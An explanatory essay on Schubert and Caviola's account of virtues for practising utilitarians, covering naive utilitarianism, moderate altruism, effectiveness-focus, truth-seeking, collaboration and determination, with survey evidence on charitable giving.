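# Virtues for Real-World Utilitarians: Schubert and Caviola on Applying Utilitarianism

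## What naive utilitarianism is, and what Schubert and Caviola propose instead

Utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. Read literally, it seems to require people with money to spare to keep giving until another gift would reduce their own well-being more than it helped anyone else. It also seems to forbid parents from favouring their own child over a stranger's, and to make lying or stealing right whenever that would maximise total well-being. Schubert and Caviola (2021), in *Virtues for Real-World Utilitarians*, argue that utilitarians who try to apply the principle are limited by their own psychology, and that they should cultivate certain character traits to overcome the worst of these limits.

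Most people live by common sense morality, the widely shared norms of everyday life, such as not lying or stealing and taking special care of one's family. Classic utilitarians, by contrast, deny that the rightness of an act depends directly on anything except consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An earlier promise, for instance, has no direct bearing on whether an act is right. It can still matter a good deal because breaking promises has consequences, and much of the dispute about applying utilitarianism is about how large such effects are.

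Naive utilitarianism applies utilitarianism by calculating the value of each act separately, while ignoring human limits and the less visible harms of breaking norms. Under uncertainty, people usually calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then adding up the results. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it beats a 50% chance of saving 150, which has an expected value of 75. The arithmetic is sound, but people leave some effects out of it. In *Act utilitarianism*, the philosopher Amanda Askell (2017) describes someone who promises to watch your purse and then gives it to the first needy stranger who comes along. Perhaps the stranger gains more from the money than you lose, so the gift looks good if you count only the money. But you also have less reason to trust this person in future, and people can't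 do much good together if they can't trust each other.

### Criterion and decision procedure

A criterion is a standard for what makes an act or a trait better. A decision procedure is the method people use to choose. A good criterion can make a bad decision procedure, even in ordinary activities. Suppose, to take another of Askell's examples, that the standard for good meditation is a mind clear of thoughts, but that people who try to clear their minds do worse at it than people who concentrate on their breath. Meditators would then do better to concentrate on their breath, even though a clear mind is still the standard for judging the session.

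Askell gives three reasons why "maximise well-being" is bad advice in much the same way. It is cumbersome, because nobody can weigh the welfare of the world before buying each can of soup. People apply it carelessly and miss the less obvious effects, as with the purse. It also alienates friends, few of whom would be happy to learn that someone was calculating how much moral good their conversation produced. These reasons matter less when someone is choosing a career or deciding where to send a year's donations, because there is time to think slowly, the stakes justify the effort, and calculating seldom conflicts with honesty or friendship. Askell thinks explicit calculation may sometimes be right for such choices, though even then she doubts whether most people should try it.

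The philosopher R. M. Hare based his account of moral thinking on this separation in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules and dispositions. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians about which rules and dispositions to have, and about what to do when the rules conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who needs only critical thinking, and a "prole", who has only intuitions. Real people are a bit of both. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) classes Hare's position as indirect utilitarianism, which distinguishes the decision procedure from the criterion. The virtues that Schubert and Caviola recommend fit easily at the intuitive level, because people can choose them by utilitarian reasoning and then act on them in everyday life without calculating each time.

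Some critics say that if utilitarians do more good by not calculating, the theory undermines itself. Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, replies that these critics have confused utilitarianism with the naive version of it. Chappell compares the prudent utilitarian to an archer on a windy day, who aims to one side of the target in order to hit it. In the same way, a utilitarian who distrusts a quick calculation in favour of theft is still trying to do the most good, but allows for the fact that such calculations are usually wrong. This is different from rule utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. The prudent utilitarian treats rules and habits as a means to doing the most good, and still judges whether an act is right by its own consequences.

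As grounds for distrusting the sums, Chappell quotes a list by the philosopher J. L. Mackie:

- People lack the time and energy to calculate.
- They usually lack the information too.
- Their own interests and affections distort their judgement.
- Even when they see the right choice, weakness of will may stop them from making it.
- Others misuse a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones.
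- A morality that demands too much is worse than useless, because nobody comes close to living up to it.

About half of this concerns the person doing the calculating, and better data wouldn't help with that half. Schubert and Caviola begin roughly there.

The classical utilitarians already knew most of this. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, did not expect people to calculate utility before every moral judgement. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that if people produce more happiness by acting from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives. Few philosophers, if any, have defended act-by-act calculation as a way to live. So naive utilitarianism is more a mistake that people may make when they start applying the theory than a school of thought.

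But one reader, replying to Askell, pointed out a gap in the argument. A utilitarian who gives up careful calculation doesn't have to adopt common-sense norms. They could instead rely on quick, rough estimates of the consequences, and might conclude that they should be unkind. Getting from "don't calculate everything" to "be honest and kind" takes a further, largely empirical argument about the effects of honesty and kindness.

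### How effective altruism differs

Much of the experience that Schubert and Caviola draw on comes from effective altruism, a project and community dedicated to finding the most effective ways to help others and acting on them. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) write that effective altruism emerged around 2010. It is easily confused with utilitarianism because many of its members are utilitarians, but they do not have to be.

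The difference shows in how Caviola states the central question of effective altruism: if people want a fixed stock of resources to do as much good as possible, how should they use it? The question is for people who already have this aim, and it takes the amount of resources as given. Utilitarians go further and hold that everyone ought to have this aim and that nothing else matters in itself. Someone who thinks that lying is wrong whatever the consequences, and that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, can still want the money they donate to save as many lives as possible. Chappell (2022) even argues in *Beneficentrism* that almost all the important practical implications of utilitarianism follow from the much weaker claim that it is really important to help others, however distant or different they may be. If that is right, much of the advice to utilitarians should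 also help people who reject the theory.

### From a talk in Berlin to a book chapter

Stefan Schubert works across philosophy and moral psychology. In *Psychology of Effective Altruism*, Schubert (2018) presented research with Caviola on why people donate ineffectively, and he has also studied how people judge the prospect of human extinction. Lucius Caviola is a moral psychologist who studies what stops people from helping effectively. He co-founded and used to direct the Effective Altruism Foundation, which has incubated charitable and political projects. Both men write as members of the effective altruism movement, which gives them a close view of how people apply these ideas. Their membership is also relevant when they offer the movement as evidence that people can acquire a virtue.

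At the EAGx conference in Berlin on 20 November 2017, Caviola (2017) warned in *Against naive effective altruism* that people could misinterpret effective altruism or apply it without reflection. He argued that because human cognition is limited, explicitly trying to do the most good can sometimes go wrong. The dangers he named were disregard for important interpersonal values, bad life choices and psychological harm, unbalanced views and, at worst, forms of fanaticism. Most of these harm the altruist or people close to them, and can arise well before anyone goes as far as stealing for charity. He proposed understanding the biases behind these dangers and developing countermeasures. The later list of virtues seems to be an attempt to specify those countermeasures.

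Schubert was working on related questions. In 2017 he, Ben Garfinkel and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that communities of do-gooders should be exceptionally considerate, and in 2020 he gave a talk on naive effective altruism and the danger of neglecting psychology. The joint paper followed as a preprint dated 3 August 2021, and a shorter version appeared as a guest essay on the website of an online textbook of utilitarianism. The essay must date from 2022, because its reading list includes work from that year and gives the full chapter as forthcoming, and Chappell quoted from it on 11 November 2022. Somebody has updated the page since, as the note on the authors mentions their 2024 book. The full version, Schubert and Caviola (2023), is the chapter *Virtues for real-world utilitarians*, on pages 163 to 184 of the collection *Experiments in Moral and Political Philosophy*. The list of virtues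 did not change between preprint and chapter.

When a reader of the preprint asked online what the paper was for, Schubert gave two purposes. One was to advise people who already believe in utilitarianism, inside and outside the effective altruism community. The other was to show that utilitarianism in practice isn't about breaking rules and calls for traits most people view positively, such as truth-seeking and collaboration. He hoped this would give utilitarianism a different, more positive image.

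The second purpose calls for some caution. Another reader of Askell noticed that writers on utilitarian decision procedures tend to exaggerate utilitarianism's overlap with common sense morality. They have a motive to do so, since the overlap makes the theory more palatable to outsiders and to utilitarians themselves. This reader's example was the claim that utilitarianism justifies strong partiality towards one's own children, which writers tend to assert without much argument. Schubert and Caviola may still be right about the overlap, but each point of agreement with common sense needs its own evidence, and a conclusion shouldn't gain credibility from being comfortable.

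### The six virtues and the ordinary ones

For Schubert and Caviola, a virtue is a character trait that leads a person to do more good. Utilitarians can judge traits as well as acts by their consequences, so they can evaluate patience or courage the same way they evaluate a donation. In virtue ethics, by contrast, good character is the foundation of morality and doesn't need to be justified by its consequences. Schubert and Caviola select traits that greatly increase the good one does and that people can realistically acquire. They choose six, each of which addresses a particular psychological obstacle.

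| Virtue | What it involves | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate altruism | Giving some of one's resources to others, well short of almost everything | Selfishness |
| Moral expansiveness | Caring about people far away, future people and animals | Partiality towards one's own group |
| Effectiveness-focus | Choosing the ways of helping that do the most good | Feelings that don't grow with the size of a problem, and attachment to favourite causes |
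| Truth-seeking | Finding out which ways of helping those are | Motivated reasoning, overconfidence and other biases |
| Collaborativeness | Working with other utilitarians and compromising with people who hold other moral views | The wish to pursue one's own projects, and outrage at other people's morals |
| Determination | Acting on utilitarian principles persistently and deliberately | Inertia, and settling for "good enough" |

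The first row includes the word "moderate" because of the limits of human psychology. Schubert and Caviola hold that utilitarians have no basic reason to put themselves first, but do have practical reasons, such as avoiding burnout, to keep some resources for themselves. On the same practical grounds, they allow utilitarians to favour their families in private life.

The six virtues build on ordinary ones, such as honesty, trustworthiness and kindness. These still apply because lying, stealing and other instrumental harm (harming someone as a means to a greater good) tend to damage trust and reputation more than utilitarian calculations account for. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) similarly argue in *Utilitarianism and practical ethics* that utilitarianism supports many common sense prohibitions and virtues in practice, and is distinguished by its emphasis on doing good in more expansive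 and efficient ways. Schubert and Caviola call their position a middle way. They reject the idea that utilitarianism, properly applied, amounts to no more than common sense morality, because some charities and jobs do far more good than others and common sense does little to encourage people to look for them.

In the preprint, Schubert and Caviola call their list of virtues tentative and a starting point for further research. They expect that some of the virtues will need refining and that others should be added. One early reader wanted kindness at the top of the list, arguing that kind people will find the other virtues easier to acquire. That could be true, but it is a conjecture about psychology, and the reader supported it mostly with anecdotes.

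Schubert and Caviola have since regrouped the virtues in "Effective Altruism for Mortals", the last chapter of their 2024 book. Writing for effective altruists in general, they name expansive altruism, effectiveness-focus and truth-seeking as the three core virtues, and treat determination and collaborativeness as additional ones that effective altruists often emphasise. Expansive altruism is the willingness to help others whether they are close or distant, so it covers most of what moderate altruism and moral expansiveness covered before. The moderation now comes from a budgeting rule, under which people set aside a share of their resources for doing the most good and spend the rest as they like. Schubert and Caviola still endorse honesty, trustworthiness and kindness, and they call the belief that effective altruists may drop these virtues "naive effective altruism".

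The merger hardly changes the practical advice, but it seems to reflect Schubert and Caviola's research into how people differ. They found that the moral outlook of effective altruism consists of two psychological factors, expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. "Give a fair amount" and "care about distant strangers" may therefore reflect the same trait in the people who follow them, even though they are separate pieces of advice.

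## How much to give, whom to help and how to choose

Schubert and Caviola look for virtues that are both "impactful" and "acquirable". Complete selflessness might be impactful, but people can't realistically acquire it. Punctuality is probably acquirable, but it adds little to the good a person does.

To apply the tests, one needs some way of estimating how much a trait adds. Schubert offered one in a 2019 talk at the EAGx Nordics conference. He defined the impact ratio as the good a person does divided by the good that person could do, and split it into three factors:

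impact ratio = altruism ratio × effectiveness ratio × alignment ratio

The altruism ratio is the amount of money, time and other resources a person gives to others, divided by the amount they ideally should give. Someone who gives 2% of their income and ideally should give 20% has an altruism ratio of 10%. The effectiveness ratio is how much a person achieves per unit of those resources, divided by how much the most effective option would achieve per unit. The alignment ratio accounts for the fact that people may have the wrong goal. It is how effectively their work advances the correct moral goal, divided by how effectively it advances their own goal. Schubert's example is someone who tries to maximise welfare in Sweden in the short run, when the correct goal is to maximise everyone's welfare over the long run.

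In his worked example the three ratios are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the impact ratio is 1/24. None of the three looks disastrous alone, but together they mean the person does only about 4% of the good they could have done. The smallest ratio leaves the most room for improvement. Raising the altruism ratio to 1 would double the person's impact, whereas raising the alignment ratio to 1 would quadruple it.

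Schubert called the formula "somewhat simplified" and thought it not quite correct. One problem is that when you multiply the effectiveness and alignment ratios, the person's effectiveness towards their own goal cancels out. This leaves their effectiveness towards the correct goal divided by the best anyone could achieve towards the *person's own* goal. The divisor should be the best anyone could achieve towards the correct goal, so the formula works only if the two maximums are equal. The formula also treats the three factors as independent, which they often aren't. For example, someone who gives until they burn out will probably work less effectively too.

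### Moderate altruism

Schubert and Caviola give three reasons to stop well short of giving away almost everything. Extreme givers are more likely to burn out, and then they do less good. They may put other people off utilitarianism and off communities with many utilitarian members. They also lose much of their incentive to earn. Someone who resolves to give away everything above a fixed living allowance keeps nothing from each extra dollar they earn, as if they faced a 100% marginal tax rate. Schubert and Caviola doubt that even committed utilitarians can suppress their selfish impulses over the long term, so they expect such a person to become less productive.

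The first two reasons depend a good deal on the person. Someone with modest tastes may give away half their income without strain, and someone who gives privately puts nobody off. Schubert and Caviola also infer that there are strong psychological obstacles from the fact that very few people donate a kidney to a stranger or give away nearly all their money, but rarity is weak evidence of such obstacles. They write in their 2024 book that when they and Jason Nemirow asked 170 people to name a highly effective charity, only five named one that expert researchers had identified. Choosing charities well is therefore also rare, yet they think people can learn it. Schubert gave a better argument in his 2019 talk when he said that most people would mind losing a large part of their income more than they would mind dropping a particular charity.

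The tax argument is more precise, but it rules out less than it may seem to. For example, two hypothetical people might each earn $60,000 when they give nothing. One enjoys the work, and the other does it mainly for the money.

| Share given away | Enjoys the work: earns | Gives | Works for the money: earns | Gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60,000 | $6,000 | $58,000 | $5,800 |
| 30% | $58,000 | $17,400 | $45,000 | $13,500 |
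| 50% | $54,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| 70% | $48,000 | $33,600 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Neither of them should give everything, because both would then stop earning. Of the shares in the table, 70% produces the largest donation from the person who enjoys the work, and 30% produces the largest from the person who works for the money, so the argument doesn't set one amount for everyone. It also depends on whether people give a share of their income or a fixed sum. Someone who gives $15,000 a year whatever they earn keeps every extra dollar, so they have as much to gain from extra work as someone who gives nothing.

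Schubert and Caviola think most people could do at least a hundred times as much good by choosing more effective ways to help, whereas going from moderate to extreme giving would add much less and probably be harder psychologically. In their book, they add that it is hard to persuade people to double their donations, and that success would "only" double their impact.

The formula alone doesn't justify moderate giving, because its factors multiply. Suppose a donor gives $5,000 a year to an average charity, which does one unit of good per $1,000. Doubling the gift would add five units of good. If the donor first switched to a charity a hundred times as effective, doubling the gift would add 500. So finding a better charity strengthens the case for giving more. To conclude that utilitarians should settle for moderate giving because effectiveness matters more, Schubert and Caviola also need the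 premise that effort spent on one virtue leaves less for the other.

Giving more and giving better sometimes compete for limited attention or willpower. A campaigner with one minute of a stranger's attention, for example, has to choose which to encourage. The conflict is less convincing for an individual donor, partly because Schubert himself thinks that researching the best interventions is "quite low-cost". If the research takes a few evenings, it can hardly use up the willpower someone needs to go from giving 10% to giving 20%. Comparing the benefits of giving more and giving better provides a good reason to choose a better charity *first*. The case for stopping at a moderate amount still has to rest on burnout, other people's reactions and incentives, and how much is moderate will vary from person to person.

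### Moral expansiveness

Utilitarians must also decide whom to help. In private life, they may favour family and others they are close to, but they should not favour a cousin when hiring. Apart from this private exception, they should not favour compatriots over foreigners, people alive now over future people, or humans over other animals.

The main reason for drawing the line between family and larger groups is feasibility. Partiality towards kin has deep evolutionary roots and has proved hard to change. Schubert and Caviola note that communal child-rearing on Israeli kibbutzim largely failed because parents wanted to keep their special relationship with their own children. Partiality towards a nation or a species seems weaker to them, since it rests on group membership alone. They also think it has weakened over time, and cite the philosopher Peter Singer's account of moral concern expanding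 to include more groups. Becoming impartial about one's family would also upend one's life, whereas becoming impartial between nations mostly affects donations, votes and perhaps the choice of a job. The gains from impartiality between nations and species are also large, because money goes further in poor countries and few donors support work on factory farming.

The evidence on animals is less encouraging than the historical argument. When Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber asked people to divide $100 between a charity for dogs and a charity for pigs, they gave the dog charity $69 on average. Schubert and Caviola also cite an estimate that 95% of US donations to animal charities go to charities for companion animals and 3% to charities for farmed animals. *Pulse 2024 public attitudes towards charitable cause areas* estimated from a survey of Americans that about 75% of adults would rate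 cancer research as more important than farmed animal welfare. People also still favor their own group over other groups of people. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) repeated earlier experiments on charity with 1,403 Americans and again found a preference for helping one's own group, by about half a standard deviation.

These figures describe the general public, and people who are trying to be impartial may well do better. But concern for animals affects private life, because it affects what people eat. Schubert and Caviola's point that impartiality between groups has little effect on private life is therefore more accurate for nations than for species.

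If feasibility were the only reason to exempt family from impartiality, utilitarian parents should take a drug that made them impartial without psychological harm. But they have other reasons to refuse it. Parents usually know what their own children need better than strangers do, and children do better when someone is specially devoted to them. These reasons justify giving children time and affection more convincingly than they justify spending money on them. *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the most cost-effective charities can save a life for about $2,000. At that price, a parent who spends $20,000 on private tutoring could have saved ten lives. Tutoring does a child much less good than that, so for large sums of money the exemption does seem to depend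 on feasibility.

### Effectiveness-focus

People can care about distant strangers and still choose poorly among ways of helping them. Effectiveness-focus only requires them to act on estimates of impact instead of intuitive reactions. They don't have to feel a million times more for a million victims than for one, which would be impossible.

In surveys published in 2022, Schubert, Caviola, David Althaus and Joshua Lewis found that people's willingness to help distant beneficiaries was at best weakly correlated with their willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping. In an online sample, about 14% of people averaged 5 or more on both seven-point scales, and only 3% averaged 6 or more. This is the main reason for listing moral expansiveness and effectiveness-focus as separate virtues, since people who have one may well lack the other. We can't tell from the correlation whether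 working on one makes the other easier to acquire. The two virtues may have some causes in common. Law (2026) found that empathy and reasoning ability each predicted both more impartial and more effective helping, and that people who had both were often the most willing to help in these ways.

In his 2018 talk, Schubert described two kinds of explanation for why people who want to help choose ineffective ways of doing it. Either they have other aims when they give, or they want to be effective and don't know how.

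Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018), in *Impediments to effective altruism*, provide good evidence that people have aims other than effectiveness when they give. They asked 126 people how far personal taste, as opposed to objective measures, should guide various decisions. On a seven-point scale, choosing a charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74) and well above choosing an investment (3.74) or a medical treatment (3.42). Another 401 people imagined either donating or investing $250, and picked from 18 options with ratings from 70 to 100. Only 32.2% picked the top-rated charity, while 50.3% picked the top-rated investment. With just three options the figures were 46% and 64%, so the difficulty of comparing many options doesn't explain the gap.

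Schubert and Caviola draw particularly on another of these experiments, in which 419 people chose one of three medical research departments to fund. Some saw ratings of how much patients would benefit from extra funding: 92 for arthritis, 86 for heart disease and 74 for cancer. According to Schubert and Caviola, most donors who saw the ratings still chose cancer research. But 74 is not far below 92, and cancer is deadlier than arthritis. One reader of *The “Warm Glow” of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, objected that people may reasonably put life-threatening diseases first. In a further study, Berman and colleagues used ratings that ranged from 0 to 100. More people then chose the top-rated option, but they still did so less often for charities than for investments.

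In the experiment on medical research, the researchers also asked some participants to imagine that they were the president of the research centre, with a duty to allocate its funds. These participants chose higher-rated departments than the donors did, although nobody had trained them or argued with them. So ordinary people can choose by effectiveness when they feel responsible for the outcome. This is some evidence that people can acquire the virtue, and utilitarians might make some progress towards it by treating their donations as money they hold in trust for others.

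### The hundredfold claim

People may also choose badly because they think the choice hardly matters. Caviola and colleagues asked several groups how much more cost-effective the best charities for the world's poorest people are than average ones, measured in lives saved.

| Group | Number of people | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 168 | 1.5 to 2 times, depending on the wording |
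| People on the University of Oxford campus | 200 | 2 times |
| Effective altruists | 861 | 50 times |
| Experts on global poverty and charity evaluation | 45 | 100 times |

The claim that the best charities do a hundred times as much good rests mainly on the experts' median, which gives it only modest support. The experts' estimates ranged from about 2 to 450,000, and a quarter of them said 14 or less. The researchers had written the question for lay people and warned the experts that it might be underspecified. They also report, in the *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness*, that the experts' self-rated expertise did not correlate significantly with their estimates. At least half of the experts said 100 or less, so Schubert and Caviola go beyond the survey when they write "at least 100 times". Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021),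 in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, go further and write "hundreds of times", although three quarters of the experts said 200 or less.

They also compare the best charities with "typical" ones, whereas the experts estimated the gap between the best and the average. These comparisons can give very different results if a few charities do far better than the rest. Suppose nine charities each save one life with a given sum, and a tenth saves 100. The best charity is then 100 times as effective as the typical one, but only about nine times as effective as the average, because its own result raises the average.

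For their other support, Schubert and Caviola cite a 2006 overview which estimated that the best global health interventions, such as bed nets against malaria, were 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. This figure is for interventions, not charities, and Schubert and Caviola acknowledge that every charity could in principle use the best interventions. They argue that many don't because donors rarely reward effectiveness, so an ineffective charity can keep operating.

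Individual cost estimates can also change a lot. In 2020, Caviola and colleagues gave the cost of surgery for trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, as less than $50 and the cost of training a guide dog as $50,000, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. In the 2024 book, Schubert and Caviola instead use an estimate of $1,000 for cataract surgery that reverses severe visual impairment, which lowers the ratio to 50 to 1.

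Effectiveness-focus would still be worth having if the true figure were much lower than 100. If the best charities are 14 times as effective as average ones, a donor who switches from an average charity to one of the best does 14 times as much good. Someone who gives 10% of their income couldn't match that by giving more, since even their whole income is only ten times as much. But donors who already support a very effective charity can't do much more good by switching. The survey also covered only charities that help the global poor, so its results may not apply to careers or other causes.

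People may give more effectively when they know how large these differences are. Caviola and colleagues asked 423 people to imagine donating $100, either all to a highly effective charity or split 60 to 40 between that charity and an average one with similar aims. Of those who read that the best charities were 100 times as effective, 55.6% chose to give everything to the better one, compared with 38.0% of those who read that they were 1.5 times as effective.

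The results were more mixed in the supplementary studies, which used real charities and real donations. In one, people who read that the better charity was 100 times as effective gave it about $70 out of $100, not significantly more than the $64 from people who read that it was 1.05 times as effective. In another, telling people the ratio was 100 increased donations to the better charity only when the researchers added that most people guess 1.5. In a third, however, 60.0% of people gave up half of a $100 donation to find out which of five charities was the most effective when the ratio was 100, compared with 14.8% when it was 1.5.

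Information helps in some settings, but many people keep splitting their donations even when they believe the figures. Chan and Feldman also confirmed that people like to spread their donations. A utilitarian who learns that one charity does far more good than another may still feel it is unfair to give the other nothing, and needs the habit of giving to the more effective one anyway.

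## Truth-seeking, collaborativeness and determination

A donor who wants to give to the most effective charity still has to find out which one it is, and low overheads are a poor guide. In Clearer Thinking's *EA Efficacy and Community Norms* (2021), a podcast interview with Schubert, the host Spencer Greenberg imagines a charity that spends nothing on administration and all its money on vitamin D for people who don't benefit from it.

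The case for truth-seeking, collaborativeness and determination is empirical, since people who lack them do much less good. These virtues aren't part of the definition of utilitarianism. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire for measuring how utilitarian people are, covers only their acceptance of instrumental harm and their impartial concern for everyone's well-being. In *The Utilitarian Truth-Seeker*, Schubert agrees that truth-seeking doesn't belong on the scale, because a careless thinker can accept utilitarianism without contradiction. But that person will apply it badly, and so will a utilitarian who can't work with others or never gets round to acting.

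### Truth-seeking

Utilitarians have to compare very different causes, such as education and malaria prevention, or voting reform and work on climate change. Impartiality makes this harder, since effects on distant people are more difficult to estimate than effects on neighbours, and effects on people in the far future are the most difficult.

People's biases add to the difficulty. One is motivated reasoning, in which they judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion. Schubert and Caviola point out that even donors who think a favourite charity deserves no special treatment tend to overestimate how effective it is. Effectiveness-focus can't correct this, because these donors believe they are already following the estimates. Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that supports their view and neglect evidence against it. Overconfident donors guess which charity is best instead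 of asking an expert. Many people are also reluctant to think hard, which is partly why they never learn tools such as expected value.

Schubert and Caviola recommend what the writer Julia Galef calls the scout mindset, which means trying to form an accurate picture, as a scout does, rather than defending a position, as a soldier does. This involves being open-minded, working hard to find and analyse evidence, learning to reason about probabilities and deferring to experts where appropriate. It also takes epistemic humility, which means recognising how easily one's own judgement could be wrong.

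Debates about how much utilitarianism demands are mostly about money. Schubert and Caviola think its demands on belief are arguably more important in practice, and probably less draining for most people to meet. Greenberg's thought experiment supports the claim about importance. He imagines a world where everyone cares only about total well-being but reasons no better than people do today, and wonders whether they would split into tribes, each sure it had found the one true way to maximise utility. Schubert replied that some of them would be unhelpful or even harmful. More generosity wouldn't fix that, and might make things worse.

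How demanding truth-seeking is depends on the person. A donor can do much of what it requires in an evening by reading a good charity evaluator's recommendations. It is much more painful for someone who has spent ten years on a project and begins to suspect that it doesn't work. That person might well prefer to give away more money.

A reader of Schubert's essay objected that every moral theory requires people to seek difficult truths. Kantians have to work out their real motives, Aristotelians have to learn which traits help people flourish, and all plausible theories include some duty to help others. This is a good objection to the idea that truth-seeking is special to utilitarianism. But utilitarians face a stricter standard when they help. Under other theories, giving to a decent charity may be enough, while a utilitarian who could have found a much better one has fallen short.

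### Impressions and beliefs

In the interview *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Schubert explained what humility requires with a distinction from an online debate about how much modesty people should have. The distinction is between your *impression*, which is what your own evidence seems to show, and your *all-things-considered belief*, which is what you think after taking other people's judgements into account.

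Suppose six people separately study charities A and B, and each has a 70% chance of identifying the better one. You pick A and the other five pick B. If the two charities were equally likely to be better beforehand, one of the five judgements cancels yours, and the remaining four make the odds in favour of B (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. Even though A still seems better to you, there is about a 97% chance that B is better, so B is the better choice for your donation.

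But if the other five all relied on the same report, their agreement counts as one judgement, and the odds become even. This is a good reason to follow Schubert's suggestion and say "My impression is X, but my belief is Y." If people state only the beliefs they hold after deferring, their listeners can't tell five independent judgements from one judgement repeated five times.

The interviewer compared this kind of modesty to becoming a monk. Schubert thought the distinction made it easier, because people can still voice their impressions and need to be monks only when they act. He admitted that he didn't live up to this himself. He would think he had good evidence and later see that he had been overconfident. If he really followed the principle, he said, he would behave quite differently.

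He also made an exception to modesty for people who argue emotively and don't address the position they are attacking, such as professors who write poor articles about AI. When the interviewer said that such articles made him wonder whether he was the crazy one, Schubert answered that he didn't feel that way, and that this probably showed his immodesty. The exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, since opponents often look more emotive and less careful than they are.

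Schubert returned to these problems in October 2023, when he wrote about "underdeference", the failure to move towards other people's views when there is reason to, and in June 2024, when he argued that people underrate the most basic legwork of good thinking. But Schubert and Caviola warn that charity evaluators give partly conflicting advice, so people who want to maximise their impact can't let the recommendations wholly replace their own judgement. They still need enough knowledge to decide whom to trust.

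### Collaborativeness

Utilitarians can do more good if they divide the work. In the effective altruism community, some people earn money to give away, others work for the charities that receive it, and others advise people on careers. *Doing good together*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns against "single-player" thinking, in which people choose the best action on the assumption that nobody else will respond to it. This can lead people into the wrong jobs.

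| | Good done as researcher | Good done as manager |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 8 |
| Eli | 6 | 2 |

Collaboration is difficult partly because it can require people to take jobs in which they personally achieve less. Suppose Dana is better at research than at management. If she does the research and Eli manages, together they do 12 units of good. If they swap, they do 14, even though Dana personally achieves less. People also like to pursue their own projects, and they may not see how much they would gain by joining someone else's good project, because a charity's impact is less visible than a company's profits.

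Collaboration is even harder between people who disagree about morality. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, proposed *moral trade*, in which people exchange favours that matter to their moral views. For example, Alice might care much more about veganism than Bob does, while Bob cares more about global poverty. Alice could then offer to give to a poverty charity if Bob becomes vegan.

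Suppose Alice values a year of veganism by Bob at 10 and her own donation at 4, and puts the burden of donating at 6. Bob values her donation at 10 and his own veganism at 2, and puts the burden of being vegan at 5. Each uses their own scale, so we don't need to compare Alice's units with Bob's.

| | Bob becomes vegan | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice donates | Alice +8, Bob +7 | Alice −2, Bob +10 |
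| Alice doesn't | Alice +10, Bob −3 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Neither would act alone, because Alice would lose 2 and Bob would lose 3. If they trade, both gain. But each would do even better by breaking the promise while the other kept it, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both have a reason to cheat but end up worse off if both do. Alice can show Bob a receipt, but she can hardly watch everything he eats. She also can't be sure he wouldn't have become vegan anyway. 80,000 Hours note that even mutually beneficial trades often fail because it is too difficult or expensive to find a partner, check that they did their part and enforce the deal.

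A utilitarian should also consider other uses for the money. If Alice could do 20 units of good on her scale by giving it to an animal charity, she should turn Bob down, because the trade does only 14 before costs.

Explicit deals like this are probably rare. More broadly, Schubert and Caviola advise utilitarians not to say or do things that people with other reasonable moral views find objectionable unless strictly necessary. This restraint doesn't come naturally, because people often feel outrage or disgust at other people's morals. Schubert and Caviola think it has helped the effective altruism community do more good, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

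This advice conflicts to some extent with truth-seeking. If a researcher concludes that a much-loved charity achieves almost nothing, saying so will offend people, but if she keeps quiet, donors will go on wasting money and nobody will check her reasoning. Politeness can have the same effect inside a community. In the 2018 interview, Schubert worried that effective altruists weren't shutting down weak projects fast enough, and noted that people are disappointed when a project they like ends. The exception for what is "strictly necessary" allows for unwelcome findings, but people who dislike conflict will be tempted to decide that almost nothing qualifies. A sensible compromise is to reason rigorously and state the conclusions tactfully.

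### Determination

People often don't do what they intend to do, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. They plan to save for retirement but keep spending, or accept a demanding moral theory but carry on as before. Schubert and Caviola attribute the gap to inertia, attention to whatever people are talking about, and "satisficing", or settling for the first option that seems good enough.

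In their book, Schubert and Caviola describe a form of settling that they call the half-measure fallacy. A donor who loves one cause, but also wants to be effective, looks for the best charity within that cause. Suppose this charity is ten times as effective as the donor's original choice, and the best charity in the world is a hundred times as effective. Switching to the best charity within the cause increases the donor's impact tenfold, but splitting the money equally between the original charity and the best one in the world would increase it about fiftyfold.

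The result depends on how much the charities differ in effectiveness. If the best charity were only fifteen times as effective as the original, splitting the money would increase the donor's impact just eightfold, and the "half-measure" would be the better choice. In this example, splitting is better only if the best charity is more than 19 times as effective as the original.

Some people do act on their intentions. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general public. On average, the effective altruists reported giving 15.6% of their income, the organ donors 10.5% and the public 3.7%.

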